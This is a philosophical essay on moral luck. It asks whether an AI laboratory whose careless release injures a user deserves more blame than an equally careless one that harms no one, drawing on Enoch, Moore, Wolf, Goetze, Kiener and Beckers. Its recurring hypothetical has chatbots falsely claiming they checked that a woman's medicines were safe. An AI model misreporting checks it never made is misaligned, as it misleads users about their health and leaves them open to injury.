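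Saying that Brian did something worse could mean that his drive was a worse event, in the sense that an earthquake that kills thousands is worse than one that kills a few, though nobody is to blame for either. Or it could mean that he must answer for a killing because he performed one. Enoch and Marmor reply that people are responsible for their actions only under certain descriptions. Suppose the pedestrian had been about to discover a cure for AIDS. Brian's drive would then also have been an act of preventing the cure, yet few people would hold him responsible for millions of deaths. Blaming him more because his drive was a killing therefore requires a further reason, and they think any such reason would assume moral luck from the start.

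They then separate blameworthiness from the ways people react to it. The claim that Brian deserves more blame than Arnold is either true or false, but whether to punish him more severely or be angrier with him is a decision that also depends on other considerations, including deterrence and the attitude that society needs to express. So the law might have good reason to treat the drivers differently even though they are equally to blame. Likewise, a newspaper could reasonably write more about the unlucky laboratory, because its victim's story will warn other users, without suggesting that the laboratory behaved worse than its competitor.

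Enoch and Marmor challenge their opponents to find two people who differ only by luck and still seem to differ in blameworthiness itself, once the badness of the event and the fitting reactions are set aside. This is hard to do, partly because Enoch and Marmor can assign almost any feeling about Brian to one of the categories they have set aside. Some philosophers define being blameworthy as being a fitting target of reactions such as resentment, so for them blameworthiness and fitting reactions overlap. Enoch and Marmor answer that this definition gets the order wrong, since people are right to resent someone because he is to blame. They add that even on such a definition only certain core reactions could make up blame, and that punishment would not be one of them because it depends on so much else. This deals with punishment but does less about resentment, which such a definition is most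 likely to treat as core.

Enoch and Marmor's account of agent-regret has a similar gap. They imagine someone facing two handles, one of which will save a hundred people while the other does nothing. She can't tell them apart, can pull only one, and picks the wrong one. They find it much less clear that she should reproach herself than that Brian should. They suggest that drivers like Brian feel agent-regret at least partly because they can never be sure how careless they were, whereas she knows that she did nothing wrong. An engineer at the unlucky laboratory might lie awake for the same reason, wondering whether one more test would have caught the fault. But in the two-laboratory case, everyone knows how careless each company was. If it still seems right for that engineer to feel worse than her counterpart at the lucky laboratory, doubt about how careless she was can't be the whole explanation.

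Enoch and Marmor assume that the control principle has enough support to stand unless someone gives very strong reasons against it, and they do not try to prove it. In *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice*, Enoch (2008) acknowledges that the arguments on both sides start from premises extremely close to their conclusions. He makes the question easier to handle by insisting that it is about comparison. We need to decide only whether a negligent driver who hit and killed a pedestrian controlled more than an equally negligent driver who met nobody, not how far he controlled the death.

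### Blame that would have to wait for metaphysics

Matt Talbert's 2024 argument against luck in results doesn't start from control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the two cases he uses, which come from the philosopher Sara Bernstein. In one, two assassins shoot a man, and either bullet alone would have killed him. In the other, two assassins shoot a hardier man, who dies only because both bullets hit him.

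Which assassins contributed more to a death? If causing something means transferring energy to it, the first pair did, because each of them delivered enough to kill. If causing something means that it would not have happened without you, the second pair did, because either of them could have saved the victim by holding fire. Talbert's reasoning then runs as follows:

1. If an agent's causal contribution to a harm affected how much blame it deserved, people would need to know which theory of causation is correct before they could say how blameworthy each assassin is.
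2. They don't need to know this. Someone who becomes convinced of the energy theory has no reason to think worse of the first pair than she did the day before.
3. So the size of a causal contribution does not affect the degree of blame.
4. If an outcome affected blame at all, it would do so only through the agent's causal connection with it.
5. So the outcome does not affect the degree of blame either.

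Talbert explains this by saying that blame is a response to a moral affront, such as one person's disregard for another. An injury is not in itself a show of disregard, even though disregard often leads to injury.

The argument applies well to AI companies because their products often do harm in combination with other things. Suppose the woman had asked two chatbots from different companies, and both had falsely told her that they had checked and that the medicines were safe. Either answer alone might have persuaded her, or she might have acted only because they agreed. A court might have to find out which, but it seems odd to say that people must know this before they can decide how badly each company behaved in releasing a model that claims to have made checks it didn't make.

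The weak point is the move from the third step to the fifth. Somebody could agree that the size of a contribution is irrelevant and still hold that it matters whether an agent contributed at all, just as a person either is or isn't a parent. On that view, the four assassins who helped to kill someone are equally to blame, but more to blame than a fifth whose gun jammed. Talbert's cases can't rule this out, because every assassin in them plays a part in a death. His claim about affronts does apply to the fifth assassin, who had as much contempt for his target as the others did, but that claim needs separate support. The argument also concerns only the degree of blame, so people may still need a theory of causation to work out what each company is responsible for.

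### What an injury tells a judge who doesn't know everything

Outside thought experiments, hardly anyone knows how careful a company has been. Philosophers including Norvin Richards, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Rosebury use this uncertainty to explain why unequal blame seems right. People usually can't see a would-be murderer's intentions or how committed he was to his plan, and success is some evidence that he was serious. In the same way, an accident is some evidence of carelessness. Rosebury concludes that luck affects only how much blame people receive, not how much they deserve.

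Harm can be strong evidence of carelessness. Suppose that half of 1,000 laboratories are careful, each with an expected harm of 0.1 serious injuries a year, and half are careless, each with an expected harm of 1. The chance of at least one injury in a year is then 9.5% for a careful laboratory and 63% for a careless one, so about 48 careful laboratories and 316 careless ones will injure somebody. Someone who learns that a randomly chosen laboratory has injured a user should therefore raise the probability that it is careless from 50% to about 87% (316 out of 364). Of the 636 laboratories with no injuries, about 184 are careless, so a year without injuries should lower the probability to about 29%.

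The effect of the same news depends on how much the judge already knows:

| Probability of carelessness beforehand | After an injury | After a year without one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 29% |
| 80% | 96% | 62% |
| 95% | 99% | 89% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row is the two-laboratory case, in which the judge already knows that both laboratories were equally careless. If she blames the unlucky one more because an injury usually means carelessness, she is counting evidence for something she already knows.

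The top row roughly explains why people who know little about either company react so differently to the two. It is reasonable to be much more suspicious of the unlucky laboratory, and a regulator with time for only one inspection should go there. But the regulator would be wrong to conclude that the other laboratory was careful, since 29% is a high probability of carelessness for a company with a spotless record.

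The fact that a laboratory has injured someone is weaker evidence of carelessness when it has many users. If every laboratory in the example had ten times as many users, a careful one would expect one injury a year and a careless one ten. Learning that a laboratory had injured at least one person would raise the probability of carelessness only to 61%, because most careful laboratories would have done so too. Learning that it had injured exactly one would lower the probability to about 0.1%. If people trace injuries reliably, a single known victim among a company's many users is a sign that it took care, even though the company looks bad in the news.

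The argument from evidence can't fully explain why people place more blame on those who cause harm. Enoch and Marmor point out that other evidence may outweigh an accident and show that the lucky driver was more reckless. Some people still think worse of the unlucky laboratory after being told that the two were equally careless. Swenson suggests that they are overgeneralising, because they are used to treating harm as a sign of a guilty mind and keep doing so even when the minds are stipulated to be the same. Hindsight may also make the injury seem easier to foresee than it was. Defenders of moral luck think the unlucky laboratory does deserve more blame.

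### Blame the lucky laboratory more, or the unlucky one less?

Equal blame could mean treating the lucky laboratory as harshly as people now treat the unlucky one, or treating the unlucky one as leniently as the lucky one. The control principle requires the two verdicts to match but doesn't determine how severe they should be.

Harm often makes people notice how serious a risk was, which is one reason to be harsher on the lucky laboratory. Enoch and Marmor hold Brian responsible for the pedestrian's death because people know that drunk driving can cause such deaths. Arnold knew it too. If Brian's conduct deserved severe blame, it already did when he started the car, and so did Arnold's. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for criminal law in the United States, similarly prescribes the same punishment for an attempt as for the completed crime, at least for some offences. The legal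 philosopher H.L.A. Hart asked why a criminal who is equally dangerous and equally wicked should be punished less because his plan happened to fail.

The case for leniency starts from how common carelessness is. Khoury observes that people harshly condemn a negligent driver who kills, without thinking twice about their own lapses of attention at the wheel. Henning Jensen argued in 1984 that lucky and unlucky drivers are equally culpable but that people should not blame them equally. Everyone takes some risks, and blaming everyone for them would demand so much care that people could hardly function as moral agents. Enoch suggests that prison is out of proportion to the fault in many cases of negligent driving, even when the harm was serious. If punishment should never exceed what someone deserves, the unlucky driver's sentence should be much lighter, though perhaps not as light as the lucky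 driver's.

Enoch also thinks that equal blame gives people a positive reason for equal treatment. He compares it with marking two essays of equal intellectual merit. A teacher might still give one a higher mark, perhaps because its writer made more effort, but she needs a good enough reason. Anyone who wants to go easy on the lucky laboratory, or to be especially hard on the unlucky one, needs a good enough reason too.

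Equal treatment may require blaming unlucky laboratories less and lucky ones more. Suppose that a careless release deserves ten units of blame and that one careless laboratory in ten injures somebody. The public gives a hundred units to each laboratory that does so and none to the others. On average, careless laboratories then receive the blame they deserve, but one in ten gets ten times too much and the rest get too little. Equal treatment would take ninety units from the unlucky laboratory and give ten to each of the nine lucky ones.

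How many units of blame a careless release deserves depends on the risk the company took and how much it would have cost to reduce that risk, the same quantities that enter Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. Waldron's two drivers presumably deserve very little blame, so treating them equally mostly means blaming the one who crashed less. Jensen's worry about impossible standards applies strongly to the drivers, but much less to a company that could have paid for more tests. In the laboratory case, equal treatment therefore mostly means raising the blame on the company that hurt no one, since it starts with none.

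## The view that causing harm adds to a laboratory's blame

Michael Moore thinks it is right to react more harshly when harm results. In his view, someone who causes a harm that he intended or unreasonably risked is more blameworthy than someone who acted with the same intention or took the same risk but harmed nobody. Defenders of equal blame treat the harsher reaction to the unlucky laboratory as a mistake, or as a response to something other than blame.

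### What guilt might show

Moore's favourite argument appeals to experience. People feel guiltier when their carelessness has hurt someone, and he thinks the best explanation is that they really are guiltier. He adds that people facing a decision feel that its consequences will affect how good or bad the choice is.

The engineer who approved the tests at the unlucky laboratory might feel terrible, while her counterpart at the lucky one occasionally remembers the tests she skipped. Susan Wolf would say that the first engineer's extra distress is agent-regret mixed with ordinary guilt. Moore replies that people don't often confuse agent-regret with guilt.

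Gardner (2012), in *Wrongdoing by Results*, agrees with Moore that results matter morally, but argues that feelings of guilt can't prove it. To get from "she feels guiltier" to "she is guiltier", Moore has to assume that feeling guiltier is appropriate. It is appropriate only if she is more to blame, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

Moore tries to avoid the circle by saying that we can trust an emotion if it is virtuous to feel it. An engineer who felt nothing after the injury would seem a worse person. Gardner answers that an emotion is virtuous only if the thought behind it is true, so we must first know whether the thought is true. He also points out that feelings can outlast beliefs. A man who grew up among people hostile to homosexuality may still feel uneasy when he sees two men embrace, although he no longer thinks there is anything wrong with it, and his unease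 is no evidence that there is.

Moore's argument avoids circularity if it is an inference to the best explanation, like inferring from wet streets that it has rained. But then its strength depends on how weak the other explanations are. Swenson describes a habit of inferring carelessness from harm, and that habit could produce the same feelings even if the two engineers were equally to blame.

### Freak accidents and ordinary ones

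Moore also argues that people misunderstand why the control principle is attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of two gunmen who fire in the same way from the same distance. One hits his target, and an unexpected, extraordinarily strong wind blows the other's bullet off course. Nobody would ordinarily call the first gunman lucky, although he didn't control the weather. In ordinary speech, "luck" means something far from what normally happens. Moore agrees that luck in this sense shouldn't affect moral judgment, but he denies that the same is true of everything people don't fully control.

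He thinks "control" also has an ordinary meaning. In that sense, a killer who checks his bullets, tests his pistol, keeps help away and fires with the gun against his victim's head controls the death, even though he can't control everything that might prevent it. Tiffany (2023), in *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm*, quotes this example and adds a reckless builder who throws heavy debris onto a busy pavement. If a brick hits someone, the builder can hardly excuse himself by saying he didn't control who was walking past, because he could have kept the bricks on the roof.

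The injury in the two-laboratory case is ordinary in the same way. A user asks a natural question, the model gives the kind of false assurance it often gives, she believes it, and she takes the medicines. It would be different if a model wrongly told a man that a museum was open and scaffolding fell on him outside the locked building. Moore could accept that the man's injury adds nothing to the company's blame.

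Moore's test needs care when harm is rare. For the gunmen, hitting the target is normal and missing is a fluke. But a laboratory with an expected harm of 0.1 injuries a year will injure no one in about nine years out of ten. If "normal" means "usual", the unlucky laboratory's result is abnormal. Moore's point holds only if the test is how the harm came about rather than how often such harm happens. That test also fits the builder, since most of his bricks may miss.

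Even so, the argument shows only that the unlucky laboratory can't excuse itself by calling the injury bad luck. The lucky laboratory had the same control over whether it endangered its users, so someone can agree with Moore about control and still blame the two equally.

Michael Otsuka thinks a person deserves blame only if she could have avoided deserving any, but that once she has taken a wrongful risk, how much she deserves can depend on the outcome. He borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck, which is luck in a gamble one could have declined, and brute luck, which doesn't come from such a gamble. A laboratory that skips tests takes a gamble it could have declined, so on Otsuka's view it deserves more blame if harm results.

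The comparison with gambling also suggests an objection. Two people who place the same foolish bet are equally foolish, although only the loser has to pay. Otsuka's principle explains why a laboratory can't complain about having to answer for an injury, but it needs further support to show that the laboratory deserves more blame.

### Funding, rivals and founders

Gardner advises Moore to rely instead on an argument that both he and Nagel have used, and that Joel Feinberg published in an earlier form in 1962. Philosophers sometimes call it the parity argument, because it treats all kinds of luck alike:

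1. Suppose that results can't affect blame because nobody fully controls them.
2. Nobody fully controls her circumstances, her character or the earlier causes of her choices either.
3. So these can't affect blame, and neither can anything that depends on them.
4. Every choice depends on them, so nobody can deserve blame for anything.
5. But people sometimes do deserve blame, so a lack of full control can't be enough to rule out results.

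The argument is a problem for anyone who wants to judge the two laboratories only by their decisions to release, because those decisions also depended on luck. Perhaps investors lost patience that year, a rival announced a launch date a month early, or the founders happened to be impatient. With calmer founders and steadier funding, each company might have tested its model for another six months.

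Robert Hartman uses three would-be killers to make the argument. Sneezy sneezes and can't pull the trigger, Off-Target fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and Bulls-Eye kills her victim. Hartman thinks that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target because of luck in her circumstances. He argues that Off-Target differs from Bulls-Eye in much the same way, so she is probably less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye. The laboratory equivalent of Sneezy could be a third company that decides on the same careless release but loses its model in a data-centre fire the night before.

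The abstract of *Accepting Moral Luck* (2019) gives a more persuasive case of luck in circumstances. Two corrupt judges would both take a bribe, but only one receives an offer. Hartman thinks the judge who takes the bribe is more blameworthy.

Critics say that the two halves of Hartman's argument are in tension. Many people don't share his view that Sneezy is less to blame than Off-Target, since both had decided to commit murder. They are more willing to accept that circumstances matter in Nagel's example of the German who moved to Argentina, but he never planned to do anything terrible. The encyclopedia, citing Dana Nelkin, notes that his case is therefore a poor parallel to two people who fired the same shot. Eduardo Rivera-López replies instead that we should accept moral luck only where we couldn't otherwise blame anybody. On his view, we could blame nobody if we rejected luck in circumstances,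 but we can reject luck in results and still blame people. Hartman objects that this assumes the point in dispute unless Rivera-López can defend the restriction.

For the laboratories, the most natural distinction is between luck that influenced a company's choices and luck that didn't. Andrew Khoury argues that luck may affect blame by changing the quality of someone's will, meaning what she wants, intends and cares about. Funding and rivals influenced what the laboratories decided, but whether a user asked the dangerous question did not.

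Tiffany has two objections. The first concerns Oxana and Dasha, who are equally determined to kill Eve. Oxana shoots at her, but a falling chandelier blocks the bullet. Dasha has only begun tracking Eve's movements when the police arrest her on unrelated charges. Tiffany thinks that their wills are equally bad but that Oxana is more to blame. This may be true, but Dasha could still have changed her mind, as Tiffany emphasises, and Oxana made choices that Dasha never had to make. The lucky and unlucky laboratories made all the same choices, so the example gives no reason to blame them differently.

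The other objection is stronger. Khoury's line assumes that only the quality of an agent's will can affect how much blame she deserves. If the harm an act causes also makes it more wrongful, luck can affect blame through the harm as properly as through the will. The parity argument by itself can't settle whether harm makes an act more wrongful. It shows that people who reject luck in results need a reason not to reject other kinds of luck too, and Khoury has offered one that Moore's side can reasonably dispute.

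In Gardner's own version of the argument, if there were no moral reasons to bring about results, there would be no moral reasons to try to bring them about, and we couldn't judge people by their intentions either. A laboratory would have no reason to test for dangerous answers if injuries didn't matter. This refutes the view that results are morally irrelevant, but defenders of equal blame needn't hold that view. They can say that preventing injuries is the whole point of testing, and that the woman's injury is terrible, without saying that the injury adds to the laboratory's blame.

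### Blame for what a company would have done

Zimmerman accepts that all kinds of luck should be treated alike but still rejects moral luck, because he extends blame to what people would freely have done in other circumstances. On his view, someone who has done nothing wrong may be as blameworthy as a murderer, although there is nothing in particular he is to blame for. In Zimmerman's terms, this person has a degree of responsibility even though its scope is zero.

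Suppose a small research group has never released a model, but would have released one as carelessly as the unlucky laboratory did if it had faced the same investors and rivals. On Zimmerman's view, the two are equally blameworthy.

Nathan Hanna finds this kind of conclusion hard to accept. His paper *Moral Luck Defended* (2012) argues for moral luck in circumstances. The encyclopedia describes his case of Jenny, who lives in an isolated utopia so peaceful and stable that she has never developed the traits that would help her resist tyranny. In conditions like those of Nazi Germany, she would collaborate. Hanna thinks she is less culpable than someone who actually collaborated. An AI institute with secure public funding and strict inspectors might resemble Jenny, because it has never had to learn to resist commercial pressure and would cut corners if it faced any. Few people would condemn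 it as severely as a company that had already cut corners.

Other critics doubt that the view makes sense. Tiffany thinks it is close to a platitude that a blameworthy person must be blameworthy for something. Hartman argues that Zimmerman needs truths, not grounded in people's characters, about what they would freely choose. It is unclear what could make such a claim true of a board that never faced the decision.

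Zimmerman's approach faces a further difficulty when applied to companies. He concedes that it fails for features essential to who someone is, because there is no truth about what that same person would have done without them. A laboratory with different founders, funding and purpose might be a different company altogether, so there may be no answer to what the original laboratory would have done in those circumstances. Zimmerman's reply preserves the control principle but has serious drawbacks, which are a good reason to prefer Khoury's view.

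### Responsibilities that outrun control

Margaret Urban Walker thinks we should be glad that the control principle is false and that our "responsibilities outrun control". The principle would suit what she calls "pure" agents, whose moral standing depends only on what they control, but she argues that human beings would not want to live among them. Friends are dependable because they help with needs they did not cause and could not have predicted. People who accepted responsibility only for what they controlled could not be relied on to share the work of caring for others and repairing damage.

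A laboratory of this pure kind might tell the injured woman that it controlled its tests but not what she asked or whether she believed the answer. People would have little reason to trust such a company with medical questions. Those who deny moral luck reply that they can still require the company to reduce its risks in advance and prepare for whatever circumstances arise. But this reply gives little guidance on what a company should do after somebody is hurt, and Walker's point is strongest there.

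But Walker's argument supports accepting responsibility more than it supports extra blame. A good friend who has to give more help than another friend hasn't behaved worse. Likewise, a laboratory may have more to put right than its competitor without having been more careless or deserving more blame.

### How much would an injury add?

Anyone who thinks that harm adds to blame should be able to say how much it adds. Steven Sverdlik pointed out in 1988 that it isn't obvious how to do this.

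Tiffany offers a formula, which he takes from the philosophers Robert Nozick and David Brink:

blame deserved = wrongfulness × responsibility

The formula multiplies an act's wrongfulness by the agent's responsibility, which runs from 0 for someone with a full excuse to 1 for someone with no excuse. Harm adds to wrongfulness, though an act can be wrongful without causing harm. Tiffany warns that the formula doesn't allow precise calculation, but invented figures show how it works. Suppose a careless release has a wrongfulness of 10 and a serious injury adds 5. If two laboratories each make such a release and are fully responsible, the one whose release injures nobody deserves 10 units of blame and the one whose release causes the injury deserves 15. If each has an excuse that halves its responsibility, the figures are 5 and 7.5, so the excuse also halves the difference that the injury makes.

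The formula exposes a gap in Zimmerman's argument for equal blame. He says that an assassin's control ends when she fires, so nothing that happens afterwards can add to her responsibility. Tiffany replies that this doesn't show that later events can't make her act more wrongful. He imagines three attackers with equal control. Villanelle shoots Eve dead, Oxana tries to kill her and fails, and Irina intends only to wound her. Irina is less blameworthy than the other two, so something besides control affects blame. If an intention can make an act more wrongful, a death might too.

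One answer is that an attacker's intention, unlike the death, is part of the attacker's will. Tiffany admits that he has no argument against the view that we are to blame only for what goes on in our minds, but he objects that it would drastically revise ordinary morality, since Villanelle wouldn't be to blame for killing Eve at all. To show that harm matters, he imagines two dancers. Villanelle shoots one in the leg and ends her career, while a chandelier saves the other from Oxana's bullet. Two years later, the first is serving drinks in the lobby of the theatre where the second performs. Tiffany thinks the first dancer can rightly feel a resentment towards Villanelle that the second can't feel towards Oxana.

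The same is probably true of users. The injured woman may resent the unlucky laboratory more than someone who received the same false assurance but forgot to take the tablets resents the lucky one. But that may be because she lost more, not because the laboratory behaved worse. Tiffany's example will persuade people who already think the fitting amount of resentment measures blame. Others can accept her greater resentment without concluding that the laboratory is more to blame.

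If one injury adds blame, there is also the question of what a second one does. The table compares three possible rules, using the same invented figures and full responsibility:

| Rule | No victims | One victim | Ten victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every victim adds 5 | 10 | 15 | 60 |
| Only the first victim counts | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Each victim adds half as much as the one before | 10 | 15 | about 20 |

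The first rule fits Moore's reasons best. Someone who injured ten people would presumably feel guiltier than someone who injured one, and the tenth victim has as much cause for resentment as the first. Under the last rule, the tenth victim would add only about a hundredth of a unit of blame.

Adding blame for every victim has an odd effect on large laboratories, however. If two laboratories are equally careless and each expects ten injuries a year, their actual totals will differ by three or four on average. The first rule would then assign them about 60 units each on average, with a typical gap of about 18 due only to chance. The rule may also count the same danger twice. A careless release to a hundred million people is already more wrongful than one to a thousand, because it endangers more people. If a laboratory gets extra blame for the expected injuries and then more for each injury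 that happens, a defender of the rule has to explain why endangering people and injuring them deserve separate blame.

### When other people also contributed

Injuries involving AI usually have several causes. Carolina Sartorio and Sara Bernstein argue that how much someone contributes causally to an outcome can affect how responsible and blameworthy she is. Her contribution may depend on how many other people were involved, so luck can affect blame in this way too. A laboratory might deserve less blame because another company's model happened to give the woman the same bad advice. Matt Talbert objects that nobody should need a theory of causation to decide how blameworthy someone is. His objection applies more directly to this view than to Moore's, which requires only that the laboratory caused harm.

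A view that gives causation any role still has to say what counts as causing an injury. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, offers a formal definition. He designed it for decisions by AI systems, but one can apply it to companies too. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- it had control over its action;
- the action caused the outcome;
- it believed that it could have made the outcome less likely by acting differently or, if not, that it could have made itself less likely to be the cause without making the outcome more likely.

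For the second condition, Beckers counts an action as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together guaranteed the outcome, either directly or through a chain of such links. There must also have been an available alternative action that would not have led to the outcome by the same route.

This test gives definite answers in some awkward cases. Suppose the woman asks two laboratories' chatbots about her medicines, and takes them as soon as the first says they are safe. The second then gives the same false assurance. Only the first laboratory caused her injury, although Beckers would still call the second one's conduct blameworthy. Or suppose a developer sells a dangerous model to a company that decides not to launch it, and a rival launches a different model only because of that decision. If the rival's model injures someone, the developer isn't a cause of that injury.

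The last condition also rules out the excuse that if a laboratory hadn't released its model, a rival's would have given the user the same answer. Beckers considers a firing squad in which every member is sure that the others will shoot. None of them makes the death more likely, but each could have avoided being one of its causes, so each is responsible. A laboratory that expected a rival to cause the same harm would be responsible for the same reason.

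Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. It is the amount by which the agent thought its action raised the probability of the outcome, plus a weight, α, times the amount by which it raised the probability of the agent's causing the outcome. A laboratory with an expected harm of 1 has a 63% chance of injuring at least one user in a year, and cancelling the release would have reduced both probabilities to zero. If α is 0.5, the unlucky laboratory's degree of responsibility is 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.63, or about 0.95. The lucky laboratory's is zero, because it caused no injury.

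This doesn't settle how much blame each laboratory deserves. Beckers treats responsibility for an outcome as necessary for blame but not sufficient. Blame also depends on how bad the outcome was and what the agent would have had to give up to avoid it. Zimmerman could accept the two figures as a measure of what each company is to blame for. Someone who thinks harm adds to blame could use them to calculate how much it adds, but would still need a separate figure for the careless release. Because the definition relies on what the agent believed, it needs the same correction for laboratories that never look into the risk as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula does.

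The definition is more useful for dividing responsibility among several parties. Suppose a pharmacy puts a laboratory's model in its app behind a filter that blocks unsafe medical answers. Both know that the model answers one dangerous question in ten falsely, and the laboratory expects the filter to be off one day in a hundred. The pharmacy switches the filter off to save money, and that day one customer asks a dangerous question, gets a false answer and is harmed. Assuming every unfiltered false answer causes an injury, the laboratory thought its carelessness created a 0.1% chance of injury from such a question, and the pharmacy thought its decision created a 10% chance. Both caused the injury, but the pharmacy is a hundred times as responsible by Beckers's measure.

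Whether the customer is also responsible depends on what she believed. She helped cause her injury by taking the tablets, but if the app had convinced her that they were safe, she didn't think she was raising any risk, so by Beckers's definition she isn't responsible. If she had read a warning on the packet and ignored it, she would share the responsibility. The laboratory's degree of responsibility would stay the same unless it had expected its users to follow such warnings.

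## The view that harm changes what a laboratory owes, not how much it is to blame

Beckers's measure divides responsibility for an injury among those who caused it, but it doesn't determine what any of them should now do for the victim. Some philosophers think the injury in the two-laboratory case gives the unlucky laboratory duties that the lucky one doesn't have, though both are equally to blame.

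### A driver who did nothing wrong

The idea grew out of Bernard Williams's discussion of a blameless lorry driver who runs over a child. The driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting beside him in the cab. Other people will try to comfort him by bringing him closer to the spectator's point of view, and Williams thinks they are right to try. But they would have doubts about a driver who took that view too easily. In feeling agent-regret, the driver is sorry that a child has died and also wishes that he had not been the one who did it, and he may want to do something for the family.

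Williams thought it would be a kind of insanity never to feel agent-regret, though he did not claim that everyone must feel it after every accident, and he accepted that people can carry it to irrational, self-punishing lengths. Since the driver in his example is blameless, the case doesn't show what happens when bad luck follows carelessness.

### Two negligent drivers

Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, imagines two truck drivers who equally neglected to have their brakes checked, and so raised their risk of an accident by ten per cent. One kills a child. He has nightmares, can't drive for weeks and feels he must do something significant for the family. The other gets home safely. The next morning he reads about the accident, makes an appointment to have his brakes fixed and never neglects them again. He drives that same day without difficulty and feels no need to give the family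 time or money.

If the two drivers are equally to blame, it seems that they should blame themselves equally. But if both reacted like the second driver, who hurt nobody, the first one's calm would appal us. If both reacted like the first, we would worry about the second one's mental health. Wolf thinks that a reaction halfway between the two is tempting only because the actual reactions are so far apart. Taken separately, neither seems wrong. She finds the idea that the two drivers should see themselves as being in the same moral position "positively eerie".

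Wolf doesn't conclude that the first driver deserves more blame. Like Enoch and Marmor, she thinks that pointing out that he killed a child only restates the disagreement. She also says that his friends should comfort him by stressing how small his fault was and how large a part luck played, which amounts to telling him that he was no more careless than the other driver. But they would think less of him if he hadn't needed comforting.

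Wolf explains this by a nameless virtue, that of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions. Someone who has it is willing to answer for what she does, and understands "what she does" broadly, especially when somebody has to bear a loss. If she hurts a person without meaning to, she apologises instead of getting defensive. But it isn't always better to take responsibility for more and more distant harms. Wolf bases the virtue partly on generosity and partly on what she calls psychic health. People affect one another by accident as well as on purpose, and a healthy person accepts this as part of who she is.

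Voyiakis, who writes on the theory of tort law, doubts that the virtue of taking responsibility rests on either generosity or psychic health. A generous person thinks she has to do something about a misfortune, but the driver thinks he has to do something because he brought it about, and generosity can't explain that. If the unlucky laboratory paid the woman's medical bills out of generosity, it could just as well have paid a stranger's. Psychic health doesn't seem to be the test of the virtue either, since a driver shattered by taking responsibility is no less virtuous than one who feels better for it.

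Companies may also differ in how readily they take responsibility. Mason (2023), in *Pitfalls of Being in the World*, worries that preconceptions about gender, race and class affect how readily people do so. If helping an injured user is only a virtue, a conscientious laboratory will help and a shameless one won't. The woman needs an account on which she can demand something from the laboratory.

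### Making oneself responsible

Enoch offers part of such an account. He denies that results affect blame, but he thinks Williams was right about agent-regret and wrong about what follows from it. *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (Enoch 2012) distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. On Enoch's view, people have a normative power, an ability to change their moral situation by an act of will, as they do when they make a promise. They can use it to become responsible for things they would not otherwise be responsible for, such as what their child or their country has done, or the unforeseen consequences of their own actions. Sometimes they have a moral duty to use it.

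This duty gives the victim a stronger claim than a virtue does, because she can complain if the other party fails to take responsibility. But the power to take responsibility matters most when an agent isn't already responsible. The unlucky laboratory already is, because its model often gave false assurances and the injury was the kind that proper testing should have prevented. The power would matter more in the case of the man who was hit by scaffolding after a model wrongly told him that a museum was open. The laboratory could take responsibility for his injury even though nobody could have foreseen it.

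### Entangled with a machine

Two philosophers have applied these ideas to computing. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, starts from the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody is responsible when an autonomous system does harm. The argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for a harm in the ordinary way only if they caused it, controlled whether it happened, and knew or should have known that it could happen.
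2. When an autonomous system does harm, it is hard to show that any particular person meets these conditions. The system can't be responsible either, because it has no intentions and no understanding of moral reasons.
3. In everyday life, people take responsibility for what others do. If a child angrily pours gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up. We would think something was wrong with them if they only scolded the child, as a stranger might.
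4. These cases share what Goetze calls moral entanglement, which means that it is unclear where one's own agency ends and another's begins.
5. Entangled people have reason to take on some of the duties that a person at fault would have had. The more central the connection is to who they are, the stronger the reason, and a strong enough entanglement creates an obligation.
6. Computing professionals are entangled with their systems. They choose the training data, define what training rewards and judge when it is complete. They are also in the best position to anticipate harm and correct it.
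7. So they must take responsibility for harm that their systems cause, even though they are not to blame for it.

Goetze's example is a military drone that wrongly kills a child. The people who built it might owe the family an apology, compensation and an explanation. They should also adjust the system and review how they build such systems, or perhaps give up military contracts.

The two laboratories owe different things because only one laboratory's model has harmed someone. Entanglement can't by itself explain the difference, because both laboratories are equally entangled with their models. Both are also at fault. It may be hard to trace an injury to one engineer, but each laboratory controlled its tests and should have known that its model made false claims. In *Moral Entanglement*, Goetze (2021) separates three things that "taking responsibility" can mean: accepting fault, assuming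 obligations and fulfilling them. A blameless developer could assume and fulfil obligations without accepting fault, but the unlucky laboratory should do all three.

### The next best thing

Kiener bases the duty to answer for harm without fault on an idea of John Gardner's. When someone fails to do what she had reason to do, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who couldn't take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, make it up to them some other way, or at least apologise.

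Kiener extends this to duties to guard against harm. Williams's driver took every reasonable precaution, so in one sense he did all that his duty required. But the precautions were meant to keep pedestrians safe, and he still killed a child. The next best thing he can do now is answer to the parents and assure them that he cares about what happened. Shrugging the death off would show disrespect and hurt the family further, which philosophers call expressive harm. Kiener concludes that a duty to answer best explains what people expect of the driver, though he doesn't regard this argument as conclusive.

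The philosopher David Shoemaker would say that the blameless driver has nothing to answer for. He thinks people are answerable for a harm only if it reflects their judgment, and the driver has no reason to judge differently next time. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that a person who couldn't have foreseen a particular accident is still answerable, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against accidents of that type.

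On Kiener's account, the duty to answer is owed to particular people, and it survives even if they already know the facts. The driver's victims may be certain that he took care and still be entitled to hear it from him. So a laboratory that publishes a technical report on its model's false assurances has not yet answered the woman. Kiener also treats answerability as a yes-or-no matter, unlike Beckers, who treats responsibility as a matter of degree. Someone who made a small contribution to an injury still owes an answer, although a larger share may make the duty more pressing. The designer of a backup system that would have caused the same crash, but never had to operate, isn't answerable for the crash.

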